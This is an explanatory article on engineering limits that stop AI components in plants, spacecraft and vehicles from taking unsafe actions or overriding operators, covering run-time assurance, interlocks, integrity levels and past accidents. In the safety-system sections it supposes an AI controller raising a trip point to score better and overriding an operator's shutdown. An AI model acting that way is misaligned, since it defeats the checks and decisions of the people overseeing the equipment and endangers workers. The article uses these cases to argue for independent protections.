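# Restricting AI systems from executing unsafe actions or overriding critical decisions in operational systems

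## Where AI components sit in operational systems

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment and processes. It includes refinery controllers, railway signalling, office ventilation and, in the broad sense used here, spacecraft flight computers. Most of it runs on rules that engineers wrote by hand. Some operators have now added an AI component, which is a learned part, such as a neural network that steers, a planner or a language model, whose outputs can influence the equipment. A neural network has turned a small German satellite in orbit, several learning agents regulate part of a Saudi gas plant, and NASA's Perseverance rover has driven routes on Mars that an AI component planned.

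Any controller can be wrong, but a learned one is harder to predict because its behaviour comes from training rather than from rules someone wrote down. Engineers therefore build limits around it. Some limits stop commands that would injure people or wreck equipment, and others stop the AI component from reversing decisions that belong to an operator or a safety system. Where engineers can place these limits depends on the route a command takes to the equipment.

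### From sensor to actuator

In a hypothetical example, an electric heater warms liquid in a closed steel vessel that normally operates at a pressure of 6 bar and can withstand 10. A sensor measures the pressure and sends the reading to a controller, which compares it with a set-point, the value it has to maintain. If the reading is 5.8 and the set-point is 6, the controller signals the actuator, the device that acts on the process, to increase the heating power. Here the actuator is the heater's power regulator; in other systems it might be a valve, a breaker or a motor. The pressure rises, the sensor measures it again, and the loop repeats. NIST, the US standards institute, describes this control loop in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) and gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes.

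A plant has many such loops. A supervisory computer collects their readings and sends them set-points, so the output of one loop can become the target of another. An operator watches all this on a screen, changes set-points, and can switch a loop to manual control.

A safety system operates separately from the chain. On the vessel, this is a trip with its own pressure sensor, simple logic and switch, which cuts the heater's power at 8 bar. In the process industries, it is usually a safety instrumented system (SIS). According to NIST, an SIS is often independent of the ordinary control system so that a control system failure does not impair the protection, although some newer products combine the two and let them exchange data.

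The vessel also illustrates four terms. A hazard is a system state that can lead to injury, damage or loss of the mission, such as pressure above 10 bar. A safe state is a condition in which the system can remain for a stated time without creating a hazard, such as when the heater is off and the pressure is falling. A safety function is an action that brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there when a specified danger arises, such as cutting the heat at 8 bar. A backup controller is a simpler, trusted controller that takes over when a monitor withdraws control from the AI component, an arrangement known as run-time assurance. The trip stops the vessel's work, whereas a backup controller would keep it running at 6 bar, probably less efficiently than the AI component did.

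Industrial engineers usually draw industrial systems as a stack of levels called the Purdue model. Sensors and actuators sit at level 0 and local controllers at level 1, though the training organisation SANS notes that modern products often merge the two. Level 2 supervises a single process and level 3 a whole site. Business networks fill level 4 and, in many drawings, a level 5. Nasby (2019) points out in a workshop handout that the original model had no level 5 because external applications were not anticipated.

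NIST recommends firewall rules that permit connections only between adjacent levels, so a device on level 4 cannot connect directly to levels 2, 1 or 0. Under such rules, a language model on the office network has no direct path to the vessel's heater, whatever it outputs. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued jointly with other government agencies, says language models are typically used on levels 4 and 5 and predictive models on levels 0 to 3.

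### Three roles for the AI component

An AI component can advise a person, who then decides. It can change set-points within a range that engineers have fixed and leave the rest to an ordinary controller. Or it can replace the ordinary controller and command the actuator directly.

Suppose the vessel receives a kind of liquid that never appeared in training, and the AI component wrongly computes that 9 bar would be the best pressure. If the component only advises, the recommendation appears on a screen, and an operator who knows that the trip acts at 8 bar will reject it. But this protection depends on the operator's attention, and someone who has accepted two hundred sound recommendations may not read the next one closely.

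If the AI component writes set-points and requests a pressure above the permitted range of 5 to 7 bar, the controller limits the set-point to 7 bar. The vessel then runs 1 bar too high, which wastes energy and may spoil the batch, but the pressure stays well below the trip point.

If the AI component commands the heater directly, the same mistake turns the heater to full power with no ordinary controller in between. If full power raises the pressure by half a bar a minute, the vessel goes from 6 bar to 8 in four minutes, and the trip cuts the heat. Without a working trip, the vessel would reach the limit of its walls four minutes later. An attentive operator can step in within those eight minutes. In a process a hundred times faster, the operator would have under five seconds, and only the automatic protection could act in time.

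Operators sometimes move an AI component from one role to another for practical reasons. Google's data centres began in 2016 with a system that recommended cooling settings to staff. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that staff found carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get the savings without the manual work. In the later version, a cloud-based AI component reads thousands of sensors every five minutes and sends back actions. The local control system checks each action against its own constraints before carrying it out. Gamble and Gao call this direct control, but it is closer to the set-point role on the vessel, because the component acts on a five-minute cycle and the local system can reject its actions.

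Staff can turn off AI control at any time, and the site then reverts to its older control rules. Google also limited the AI to a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings. Even so, Gamble and Gao report company figures showing that energy savings rose from 12 percent at launch to about 30 percent after nine months.

Industry has since given AI more authority. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of control systems, announced that several reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error against a score, "directly and autonomously" control the removal of acid gas at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The company trained the agents on a simulator of the plant and introduced them in three phases. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, it then connected them to the existing production control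 system to use the plant's own safety functions, so on this account the agents were not given the job of protecting the plant.

### Unsafe actions and overridden decisions

Stopping an AI system from taking unsafe actions and stopping it from overriding other people's decisions are separate aims, and the vessel example shows that either aim can be met without the other.

In one case, the operator has given the AI component control of the heating and gone to look at another unit. The AI component applies full power, and the pressure rises toward 10 bar. This action is unsafe, but it doesn't override anyone's decision, because the AI component had been given control of the heating.

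In another case, the operator turns the heat off to take a sample. The AI component is still controlling to a production target, so it turns the heat back on and returns the vessel to its normal working pressure of 6 bar. This overrides the operator's decision, even though the pressure stays well within the safety limits.

The two cases require different protections, and a plant needs both. The trip at 8 bar does nothing in the second case, because the pressure never reaches that level. A lock that gives the operator's "off" priority over any command from the AI component solves the second case but does nothing in the first, where the operator had given no instruction.

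The second aim also matters for safety, though less directly. An operator may have turned off the heat because a fitter is about to open a pipe, which no sensor detects. If an AI component turns the heat back on, it endangers the fitter even if the pressure stays within its limit. An AI component that disables the trip while the vessel is at 6 bar also breaks no pressure limit and causes no immediate harm, but it leaves the vessel unprotected when the next fault occurs.

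### Trained behaviour and enforced limits

Training can support both kinds of protection by penalising the AI component in simulation whenever it goes too far, until it stops doing so. Such training is worth having, but it cannot serve as a limit, because a limit has to hold when the component is wrong, and that is when trained behaviour fails.

*LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann et al., 2025) describes a neural network that turns InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite flown in 2025, by sending a torque command to each of three reaction wheels once a second. When a wheel speeds up in one direction, the satellite's body turns in the other. If the satellite spun too fast, it would strain its flexible antennas, degrade communication and make its solar panels less effective.

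In the final round of training, the network lost points for any rotation above 10° per second about an axis. The penalty was five times the square of the excess, so the network lost 20 points at 12° per second and 500 at 20° per second. Exceeding 10° per second could still raise the total score if the manoeuvre earned more points elsewhere than it lost. The file that the team loads on board for use in orbit, about 105 kilobytes, contains the network's structure and weights, but not the scoring rule or any rule against rotating faster than 10° per second.

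A separate module, the Safety Cage, enforced the limit by comparing the satellite's measurements with limits that the operators set. If the satellite rotated faster than 20° per second about any axis, the module switched off the active controller, regardless of the network's goal, and left the satellite idle, with no commands going to the wheels. The gap between 10 and 20° per second was a deliberate buffer so that ordinary manoeuvres would not trigger the shutdown.

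The software also capped the speed of the wheels. Based on the paper's figures, a wheel capped at 1,500 revolutions a minute can turn the body, starting from rest, at up to about 12° per second around its X axis. The satellite turns much more easily around its Z axis, where even the lower cap of 700 revolutions a minute allows about 24° per second. The cap alone would therefore have kept rotation below the shutdown threshold of 20° per second on the X axis, but not on the Z axis, where the shutdown was still needed. The cap also matters after a shutdown, because a wheel that loses power and runs down gives its momentum back to the body.

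On the first flight, on 30 October 2025, the team used an earlier version of the network, whose training had included no limit on rotation. Djebko and colleagues acknowledge that it could exceed 20° per second on a large turn. They could still fly it because the Safety Cage did not depend on how the network had learned. The network settled within 1° of its target in 114 seconds. Later versions coped with wheels that failed to respond for up to 20 seconds after being switched on, a fault absent from the simulation. These results are good evidence about the network in the manoeuvres it flew, but they do not establish limits on its behaviour in others. Djebko and colleagues also note that neural networks tend to do well between the cases they trained on and badly outside them.

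A very good record does not close this gap. A component that issues one command a second and gets 99.9 percent of them right still sends about 86 wrong ones a day. Worse, the errors tend to cluster in unfamiliar conditions, so that one wrong command follows another. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a model's strong benchmark score does not establish that the whole system stays within its limits or fails safely. It favors putting checks around the model over making the model the trusted core. The paper is a research agenda, not an experiment, but its point applies to the satellite.

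An enforced limit can also be wrong. The Safety Cage depends on a working gyroscope, correct code and a sensible limit. It is part of the same attitude-control software as the controller it monitors, which is a weaker separation than the vessel's second sensor and switch provide. Its advantage is that engineers can fully examine a check that compares the rotation rate with 20° per second, without predicting what a neural network will do.

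### Space and industry

The same limits work under different conditions in a spacecraft and in a plant. An operator in the plant sees the vessel's pressure almost at once. A radio signal to Mars takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes each way, depending on the planets' positions, so an operator on Earth learns of a bad command to a rover after the rover has carried it out. In low orbit the signal is nearly instant, but operators have to wait for the satellite to pass over a ground station. InnoCube circles the Earth in about an hour and a half, and the early tests had to fit into passes of at most 12 minutes, so any protection has to be on board for the rest of the time.

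Repair differs too. A technician can replace the vessel's pressure sensor the same day, or the following week if the plant is a remote pumping station. No one will visit InnoCube to make repairs. Its operators can send new limits or a new network by radio, and they must reset the system after a Safety Cage shutdown, but they cannot fix a broken wheel.

Safe stops are harder to generalise about. InnoCube can safely sit idle because it has solar panels on every long side and gathers more energy than it uses, even while tumbling. A spacecraft that had to keep its panels pointed at the Sun could not stop controlling its attitude for long, and a lander cannot stop at all during descent. In industry, stopping is often possible but expensive. NIST notes that operators may have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead, and that restarting a component, the usual remedy in an office, is often unacceptable.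 NIST also warns that if a large generating unit drops off the grid, the imbalance can spread into a blackout over a wide area. A stop that is safe for the turbine may therefore endanger the hospitals and water works that depend on it.

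## What counts as an unsafe action, and how limits are written down

An unsafe action is a command, or a missing command, that leads to a hazard given the system's state at that moment. Shutting down a generating unit can protect the turbine one day and start a blackout the next. Similarly, a minute of heating at full power takes the pressure vessel from 4 bar to 4.5, which is harmless, but if the trip has failed, it can take the vessel from 9.7 bar to 10.2, more than its walls can withstand. A list of forbidden commands would not work here, because "full power" would have to be forbidden at 9.7 bar but allowed at 4.

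The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding unsafe actions, preferably while a system is still being designed. STPA treats a control action as unsafe if the action, "in a particular context and worst-case environment, will lead to a hazard". Engineers would not build in a command that was always unsafe, so every description of an unsafe action has to include the context.

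### Four kinds of unsafe control action

The handbook's main example is a computer that automatically brakes an aircraft's wheels after landing, once the crew has armed it. Its brake command can be unsafe in four ways, and stating the opposite of each gives a limit.

| Kind of unsafe action | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Not sending the command causes a hazard | No brake command comes during the landing roll, although the system is armed | The computer must brake during the landing roll when armed |
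| Sending the command causes a hazard | The computer brakes during a normal takeoff | It must not brake during a normal takeoff |
| The command comes too early, too late or out of order | The brake command comes too long after touchdown | It must brake within a set time after touchdown |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | Braking ends while the aircraft is still faster than taxi speed | It must not release the brakes before taxi speed |

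Leveson and Thomas leave the times and speeds for engineers to fill in. They also note that a command can stop too soon only if it has a duration. If the designers split braking into a "start" and a "stop" command, releasing the brakes at high speed becomes a stop command that comes too early, and engineers will still find it in the analysis. When a command specifies an amount, engineers also need to check the amount. The computer may brake at the right moment but too weakly, or harder on one side than the other, which turns the aircraft.

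According to the *STPA Handbook*, the four categories provably cover every form an unsafe command can take. They don't list the situations in which a command would be unsafe, so someone still has to identify situations such as takeoff. Missing commands need particular care with an AI component, because a check on outgoing commands runs only when the component sends one. Detecting a missing command requires a device that monitors the aircraft's state or a clock.

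The context also has to describe the real situation, regardless of what the controller believes. The entry should be "brakes during a normal takeoff" rather than "brakes when it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing", because the wrong belief is only one possible cause of the braking. This matters in practice because a limit that relied on the AI component's own estimate of whether the aircraft was landing would fail whenever that estimate was wrong.

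STPA assumes the worst case throughout. The crew can brake by hand if the computer doesn't, but a missing brake command stays on the list of unsafe actions, since the crew may react too late or the manual system may also fail. The resulting list is long and unranked because the method deliberately ignores how likely each case is.

### From a hazard to a formula

A computer cannot check an instruction such as "don't blind the sensor" until engineers express it as a quantity with a numerical limit. *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (McQuinn, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) defines such limits for a small simulated satellite that could inspect other spacecraft.

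The hazard is that sunlight blinds the inspection sensor. The constraint in words is that the sensor must point well away from the Sun. The measurable variable is θ, the angle between the sensor's line of sight and the direction of the Sun. The formula is:

h = θ − α/2 − β ≥ 0

Here α is the width of the sensor's field of view, 60°, and β is a safety buffer of 10°, so the sensor must point at least 40° away from the Sun. At 55°, h is 15, which leaves 15° to spare. At 36°, h is −4 and the satellite has broken the limit, although the Sun is still 6° outside the field of view.

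Other limits in the study are also written as a quantity h that must not fall below zero. For radio contact, h = α/2 − θ, where θ is now the angle between the antenna's axis and the ground station. With α at 180°, the station can be up to 90° off the axis. For temperature, h = Tmax − T, the highest temperature a component can withstand minus its current temperature. The study also includes limits on battery power, rotation rate and wear on the reaction wheels.

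A distance limit works the same way. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of an aircraft that must stay at least 30 metres from the leader of its formation, at the same altitude:

h = √((xL − xW)² + (yL − yW)²) − 30 ≥ 0

L and W mark the positions of the leader and its wingman. For two spacecraft, the limit is the same with a third coordinate added. The safe set consists of the system states that violate no safety limit, meaning those in which every such h is at or above zero.

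### Rules with a deadline

Engineers can also write limits in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold over time. The Sun limit becomes:

G (θ ≥ 40°)

G means "always". In plain English: at every moment, the sensor points at least 40° away from the Sun.

The notation is more useful for the braking deadline, which no single state can express. If the engineers choose two seconds, the rule is:

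G ((touchdown and armed) → F[0,2] brake)

The arrow means "if, then", and F[0,2] means "at some moment within the next two seconds". The whole formula means that whenever the aircraft touches down with the automatic brakes armed, a brake command follows within two seconds.

A brake command that lasts only a tenth of a second satisfies the rule, so the engineers also need the limit in the table's last row, which keeps the brakes on until taxi speed. A monitor cannot check the rule from a single reading. It has to start a clock at touchdown, and it can establish a violation only after two seconds, when the aircraft has already rolled that long without braking. A protection that enforces the deadline therefore has to apply the brakes itself earlier, say at 1.5 seconds.

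### The safe set and the recoverable states

A system can satisfy every limit and still be unable to avoid breaking one later. Suppose a spacecraft approaches a space station at 0.5 m/s, its thrusters can slow it by 0.01 m/s every second, and its only limit is that the distance to the station must stay above zero. Stopping from a speed v with deceleration a takes a distance of v²/(2a), which here is 0.25/0.02, or 12.5 metres. If the spacecraft is still moving at 0.5 m/s when it is 10 metres away, it has broken no limit, but it can no longer avoid a collision. Even if it brakes at full strength from there, it reaches the station 28 seconds later at 0.22 m/s.

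At 10 metres the spacecraft is in the safe set but not in a recoverable state. A recoverable state is one from which the backup controller can still keep the system inside the safe set. For this approach, those are the states in which the distance d is at least v²/(2a). Solved for speed, the condition is:

v ≤ √(2ad)

This is a speed limit that depends on distance. It allows 1 m/s at 50 metres, 0.5 at 12.5 metres, 0.2 at 2 metres and 0.1 at half a metre. At 10 metres it allows 0.45 m/s, so the spacecraft in the example was only about 0.05 m/s too fast. A fixed limit would work poorly because at 0.1 m/s the spacecraft would need more than eight minutes to cover 50 metres, and any faster limit would be unsafe in the last half metre.

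Hobbs and colleagues make the same distinction with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet. Their vocabulary differs, and it can confuse: they call the states that break no limit the "constraint set" and keep the name "safe set" for states from which the system can remain within the limits. Their condition for the latter is that a system that starts in the set never leaves it:

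x(t₀) ∈ C ⇒ x(t) ∈ C for all t ≥ t₀

Here x is the state and C is the set. Mathematicians call such a set forward invariant.

Whether the condition holds depends on the controller as well as the equipment. With brakes half as strong, the spacecraft needs 25 metres to stop. With its original brakes and equally strong side thrusters, it could shift 3.8 metres sideways before contact from 10 metres away, perhaps enough to miss a small satellite but not a space station. A usable limit also needs a margin for measurement error and for the delay before the brakes act. If the true speed is 0.52 m/s, for example, the stopping distance grows to 13.5 metres.

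A rotating satellite also has a stopping distance. Suppose the satellite's sensor must stay at least 40° from the Sun, and it is now at 45° and swinging toward the Sun at 1° per second. If the reaction wheels can slow the swing by 0.05° per second every second, the sensor will turn another 10° before it stops, which takes it 5° past the limit. McQuinn and colleagues account for this by including the angle's rate of change in the condition they enforce.

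The calculation is harder with several moving spacecraft. Dunlap and colleagues (2023), in *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, simulated a group of inspecting spacecraft with several limits on their motion. When one central system enforced the limits for the whole group, random trials found no scenario in which it failed to keep the group safe, but some scenarios did fail when each spacecraft enforced the limits separately. This can happen, for example, when two spacecraft approach each other at 0.5 m/s each and each controller calculates its stopping distance as though the other craft stood still. If each craft needs 12.5 metres to stop, each controller calculates that 20 metres is enough room, but together they need 25.

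### Limits in hard cases

Two limits can each be sensible but impossible to satisfy together. Suppose the approaching spacecraft has to keep its camera pointed within 10° of the station, to see where it is going, and at least 40° from the Sun. When the Sun is 20° from the station, the camera can point at most 30° from the Sun while staying within 10° of the station. A program that searches for a command satisfying both limits will find none.

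In such cases, McQuinn and colleagues let their program fall short of a low-priority limit by an amount δ, at a penalty of p·δ². The factor p is huge, for example 10¹², so the program uses this allowance only when it has no other solution. At least one limit must have no allowance.

In a simplified version that penalises the squared angles directly, equal weights would split the missing 10° evenly and the camera would break both limits, because two shortfalls of 5° give a total penalty of 50, while one of 10° gives 100. Engineers who would rather give up the buffer around the Sun than the view of the station have to set the weights beforehand to reflect that preference. Postponing the approach until the Sun has moved may be better still, but a program that only trades one pointing error against another cannot produce that solution.

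Some limits concern a quantity that no sensor measures. The braking rule depends on "touchdown", which the *STPA Handbook* suggests detecting with weight-on-wheels switches, among other inputs. If the wings still carry most of the weight after landing, the switches may stay open. The aircraft then does not brake automatically, but it still satisfies the rule "if touchdown, then brake" because the "if" part never comes true.

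A model can sometimes supply the missing value, but then the limit has to allow for the model's error. In the thermal model that McQuinn and colleagues use in their simulation, one side of the satellite is a 2-kilogram aluminium face of 300 square centimetres that absorbs 13 percent of the sunlight falling on it. Facing the Sun squarely, it absorbs 5.3 watts and, before any heat loss, warms by about 11 °C an hour. If the surface had darkened and absorbed 20 percent, it would warm by about 16 °C an hour. A controller that had no thermometer and still used the old figure would underestimate the temperature by nearly 6 °C after one hour. To protect a component that fails at 60 °C, the engineers would have to set the limit at 54 °C or below.

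A command can also be safe at every moment and still ruin the mission. Ordinary safety monitors for driving check measures such as the distance to other vehicles, the time to a collision and the distance from the edge of the road. In a driving simulator, Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, added mission limits, which require that the car can still pass its required checkpoints and reach its goal on the remaining fuel without entering restricted zones. Their monitor predicts the next steps and accepts a command only if every predicted state satisfies both sets of limits.

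They then fed the car faulty commands, such as one to skip a checkpoint, in 108 runs for each method. Without a monitor, the car completed its mission in about 44 percent of the runs. A monitor that checked only driving safety and switched to a backup controller also reached 44 percent, and it detected none of the mission faults. With the new monitor, the car completed its mission in 73 percent of the runs.

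A monitor that checked the mission rules only against the present state had a detection rate of 41 percent, but the car completed no more missions with it than without it, because the monitor often stepped in too late to save the mission. The spacecraft at 10 metres had the same problem, with distance in place of fuel and checkpoints. The 73 percent figure is weak evidence about real cars, since Tsai and Hariri designed both the faults and the monitor. Mission limits should usually rank below collision limits. A car should use up the fuel for the rest of its route if that is the only way to avoid a crash.

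A hazard that nobody listed is the hardest case, because it has no formula. In the approach example, the only listed hazard is a collision, so hard braking close to the station always counts as safe. But the braking thrusters fire toward the station, and their exhaust could damage its solar panels. STPA gives analysts a chance to notice this when they ask in which situations the brake command could do harm, but only if one of them thinks of the exhaust. They would then find no listed hazard to connect it to, and the *STPA Handbook* advises them to consider adding one.

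### Task and movement space in EU law

Engineers can reduce that dependence by writing down what a machine may do and barring everything else. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), takes this approach to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. The control system of such a machine must not cause it to perform actions "beyond its defined task and movement space".

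The regulation doesn't define this phrase, so manufacturers have to work out the boundaries for each machine. For a robot arm that loads pallets, the movement space could be a box, and the limit is easy to write because every part of the arm must stay inside it. If the arm moves at 1.5 m/s and can slow by 5 m/s every second, it needs 22.5 centimetres to stop, so it has to start braking at least that far from the edge of the box. The task is harder to write down, because any worker who reads "load the cartons onto the pallet" knows not to throw them, but a computer needs separate limits on grip force, speed at release and so on. Keeping the arm inside the box does not reduce the danger from hazards there that nobody thought of.

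The regulation also requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. For example, the arm may learn a faster route inside its box, but it may not expand the box if people could be standing in the added space. It must also always be possible to correct the machine to keep it safe.

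These rules cover only part of the equipment that AI components control. They exclude aircraft, ships, trains and most road vehicles, but usually cover the machinery mounted on them. The technical annex defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, which leaves out the loss of a mission.

The main requirements of the Machinery Regulation apply from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended it in July 2026, but a Northern Ireland Assembly note on the amendment gives the same date. The amendment matters more for AI-specific rules because it took machinery out of the directly applicable high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act, according to Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, an opinion piece critical of the change. The European Commission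 has until August 2028 to write comparable safeguards into the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that harmonised standards for AI under the regulation are not yet available, but its essential safety requirements remain fully applicable. In the meantime, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act.

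## Independent safety systems and interlocks

A written limit provides protection only if a device enforces it, even when the AI component fails. On the heated vessel, that device is the 8-bar trip, a small version of a safety instrumented system (SIS).

### From the trip's sensor to its switch

An SIS has three parts: a sensor that measures the dangerous quantity, a logic unit that compares the reading with a fixed limit, and a final element, usually a valve or a breaker, that acts on the process. When the trip's sensor reads 8.1 bar, the logic unit opens a switch in the heater's supply cable. This cuts off current to the heater even if the AI component keeps commanding full power.

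All three parts of the trip have to be separate from the ones the AI component uses. If they shared a pressure sensor and it stuck at 5.9 bar, the AI component would keep heating to reach its target of 6 bar, and the trip would never act because the reading would stay below its threshold. Sharing the final element is just as bad. If the trip could cut the heat only through the power regulator that the AI component commands, a regulator jammed at full power would leave neither able to stop the heating.

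Larger systems often have three sensors and trigger a shutdown when any two read above the limit. A single faulty sensor then can't prevent a shutdown by sticking at a low reading or cause one by sticking at a high reading.

The AI component can safely read measurements from the SIS but must have no write access to it. With write access, it could raise the trip point from 8 bar to 11, switch on the bypass that technicians use during maintenance, or rescale the sensor so that 10 bar reads as 7. It could also reset the trip after a shutdown and start heating again. The component could do any of this without being malicious. If a learning controller loses points for the production lost in each shutdown, and it can change the trip point, raising it is an easy way to score better. A language model asked to reduce nuisance alarms might also raise the trip point.

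A permission setting inside the AI component's own software is weak protection, because the fault that produces a bad command may also corrupt the setting. Having no connection that could carry the command is better. For operational technology in general, CISA and its partner agencies recommend pushing data out to the AI system so that it needs no standing access to the control network. They suggest one-way transfer where data has to reach business networks. If an SIS sends its readings through a one-way link, the AI component receives the pressure data it needs but cannot change the trip.

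### Hardwired and software interlocks

An interlock makes an action impossible unless a stated condition holds. Suppose the vessel has a lid that workers open for cleaning, and the heater must not run while the lid is open. A hardwired interlock is a switch in the heater's supply cable that closes only when the lid is closed. Opening the lid cuts power to the heater, whatever any computer commands. In a software interlock, a lid sensor sends a signal to the controller, and a line in the controller's program discards heating commands while the lid is open.

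A software interlock is cheaper and far more flexible than a hardwired one. It can combine ten conditions, and engineers can change it in an afternoon. But it works only if the program is running, reads the right sensor and still contains the interlock code. A hardwired interlock can also fail, for example if its contacts weld together or a worker tapes the switch down, but such failures are few enough to list, and no output of the AI component can cause them.

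It isn't always obvious whether a plant has a hardware or a software interlock. Leveson's *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written thirty years after the accidents, notes that software often controls the remaining hardware backups. If a program decides when a vessel's lid switch opens, the interlock is a software one, even though the switch is physical.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), contained no AI, but it shows what can happen when software takes over safety functions from separate hardware. The previous model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits to monitor the electron beam and mechanical interlocks to keep the machine in a safe configuration. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that AECL decided not to include all of these protections in the new machine and relied more on software.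 Only eleven Therac-25s were installed, but between June 1985 and January 1987 six patients received massive overdoses, and some of them died.

Investigators later found that the older Therac-20 had software faults related to those in the Therac-25. Nobody had noticed them because the Therac-20's hardware interlocks had prevented any injury. The two machines differed in other ways, but the comparison is close to a controlled experiment.

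The Therac-25's dose measurement also failed, because its radiation detectors saturated under the concentrated beam and indicated a low dose. A protection system's sensors have to work under the worst conditions the system guards against. On the vessel, a pressure gauge that can't read above 7.5 bar would make an 8-bar trip useless, however independent the trip was.

In November 1985 a Canadian regulator asked AECL to add hardware interlocks to the Therac-25, its radiation therapy machine. Four of the machine's six overdoses came after that letter. AECL kept looking for the particular fault behind each accident, and at one point it blamed a small switch even though its engineers could find nothing wrong with it. The changes it announced in 1987 included a circuit that shut off the beam after a single pulse if the radiation was too strong. Leveson and Turner describe this as an independent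 mechanism against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors, since it works even if no one has found those faults. The US Food and Drug Administration still considered the plan insufficient and also asked for a hardware interlock to prevent the beam from starting when the turntable that moved equipment into it was in the wrong position.

### Integrity levels

Rausand explains in *System Reliability Theory* that a safety function needs two kinds of requirement. One states what the function does, such as cutting the heat at 8 bar. The other, the integrity requirement, covers how likely the function is to work when needed.

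IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, divides this probability into four safety integrity levels (SILs), which IEC 61511 also uses for the process industries. For a function that acts only occasionally, the measure is the probability of failure on demand, the share of dangerous situations in which the function doesn't respond. Engineers Ireland gives the probability range and matching risk reduction for each level, and PR electronics, a maker of industrial signal equipment, gives the exact boundaries.

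| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |

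A trip that fails exactly once in 1,000 demands is therefore at the top of SIL 2, and SIL 3 starts just below that failure rate. The last column applies to functions that must act more than once a year.

The probability that a trip fails when needed depends on maintenance as well as on the equipment. A trip may sit idle for years, so a fault in its switch can stay hidden until the trip has to protect the vessel. Suppose such a fault arises on average once in 500 years of service and technicians test the trip every year. A fault then goes unnoticed for half a year on average, and the probability that the trip is out of order at any given moment is 1/500 × 1/2, or 0.001. If technicians test the same trip only every five years, the probability rises to 0.005.

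To qualify for a level, a system needs a low enough calculated failure rate, and it must also meet the standard's requirements for minimum redundancy and for how engineers design and check it. The additional requirements are there because design mistakes don't occur at random the way switch failures do, so a failure rate doesn't capture them.

### Independence and common-cause failure

Two protections are independent if the failure of one makes the failure of the other no more likely. Engineers may then multiply the probabilities. If the vessel has one dangerous excursion a year, and the trip fails once in 1,000 demands, the expected rate is:

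1 × 0.001 = 0.001 accidents a year

That is one accident in 1,000 years. A common-cause failure is a single event that disables several parts at once, and it makes this multiplication wrong. Suppose the trip's logic runs on the same computer as the AI component. In 1 of 100 excursions, the fault that makes the AI component overheat the vessel also freezes the trip. In the other 99 the trip works as before:

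0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.011 accidents a year

The accident rate is eleven times higher, or about one accident every 91 years. The shared fault accounts for roughly ten of every eleven accidents, although it affects only one excursion in a hundred.

Moving the trip to its own computer would therefore help more than making it more reliable. A trip that is ten times more reliable would reduce the rate by only 8 percent, from 0.0110 to 0.0101. If a separate computer cut shared faults to 1 in 1,000 excursions, the rate would fall to 0.002.

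Adding sensors also helps less than it seems, because sensors can fail together. If each of three sensors fails one time in 100 and the trip needs two working ones, the trip fails about 3 times in 10,000 when the failures are independent. If a tenth of each sensor's failures instead come from a shared cause, such as a technician calibrating all three against a faulty gauge, the trip fails about 12 times in 10,000.

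The AI component's behaviour still affects the accident rate when the trip is fully independent. If the component causes ten excursions a year, the rate rises from 0.001 to 0.01 accidents a year. The trip also moves into the frequent-use category, where the standard applies the hourly failure rates.

All these calculations assume that analysts have identified every important cause of failure. AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy, but it left out programming errors, and Leveson and Turner found no justification for the figure. After the second overdose, the company fixed the suspected switch, and safety was then claimed to have improved by five orders of magnitude. Leveson and Turner suspect that this figure came from multiplying the switch's failure probability by those of the other interlocks. Even if the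 multiplication was correct, the result would reveal very little about the machine's safety because it excluded the software.

### A protection that switched off when the computer took over

On 18 March 2018 a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo, had factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Both worked when a person was driving but switched off automatically when Uber's driving system took control. In the vessel calculation, this corresponds to a trip that is unavailable in all 100 excursions.

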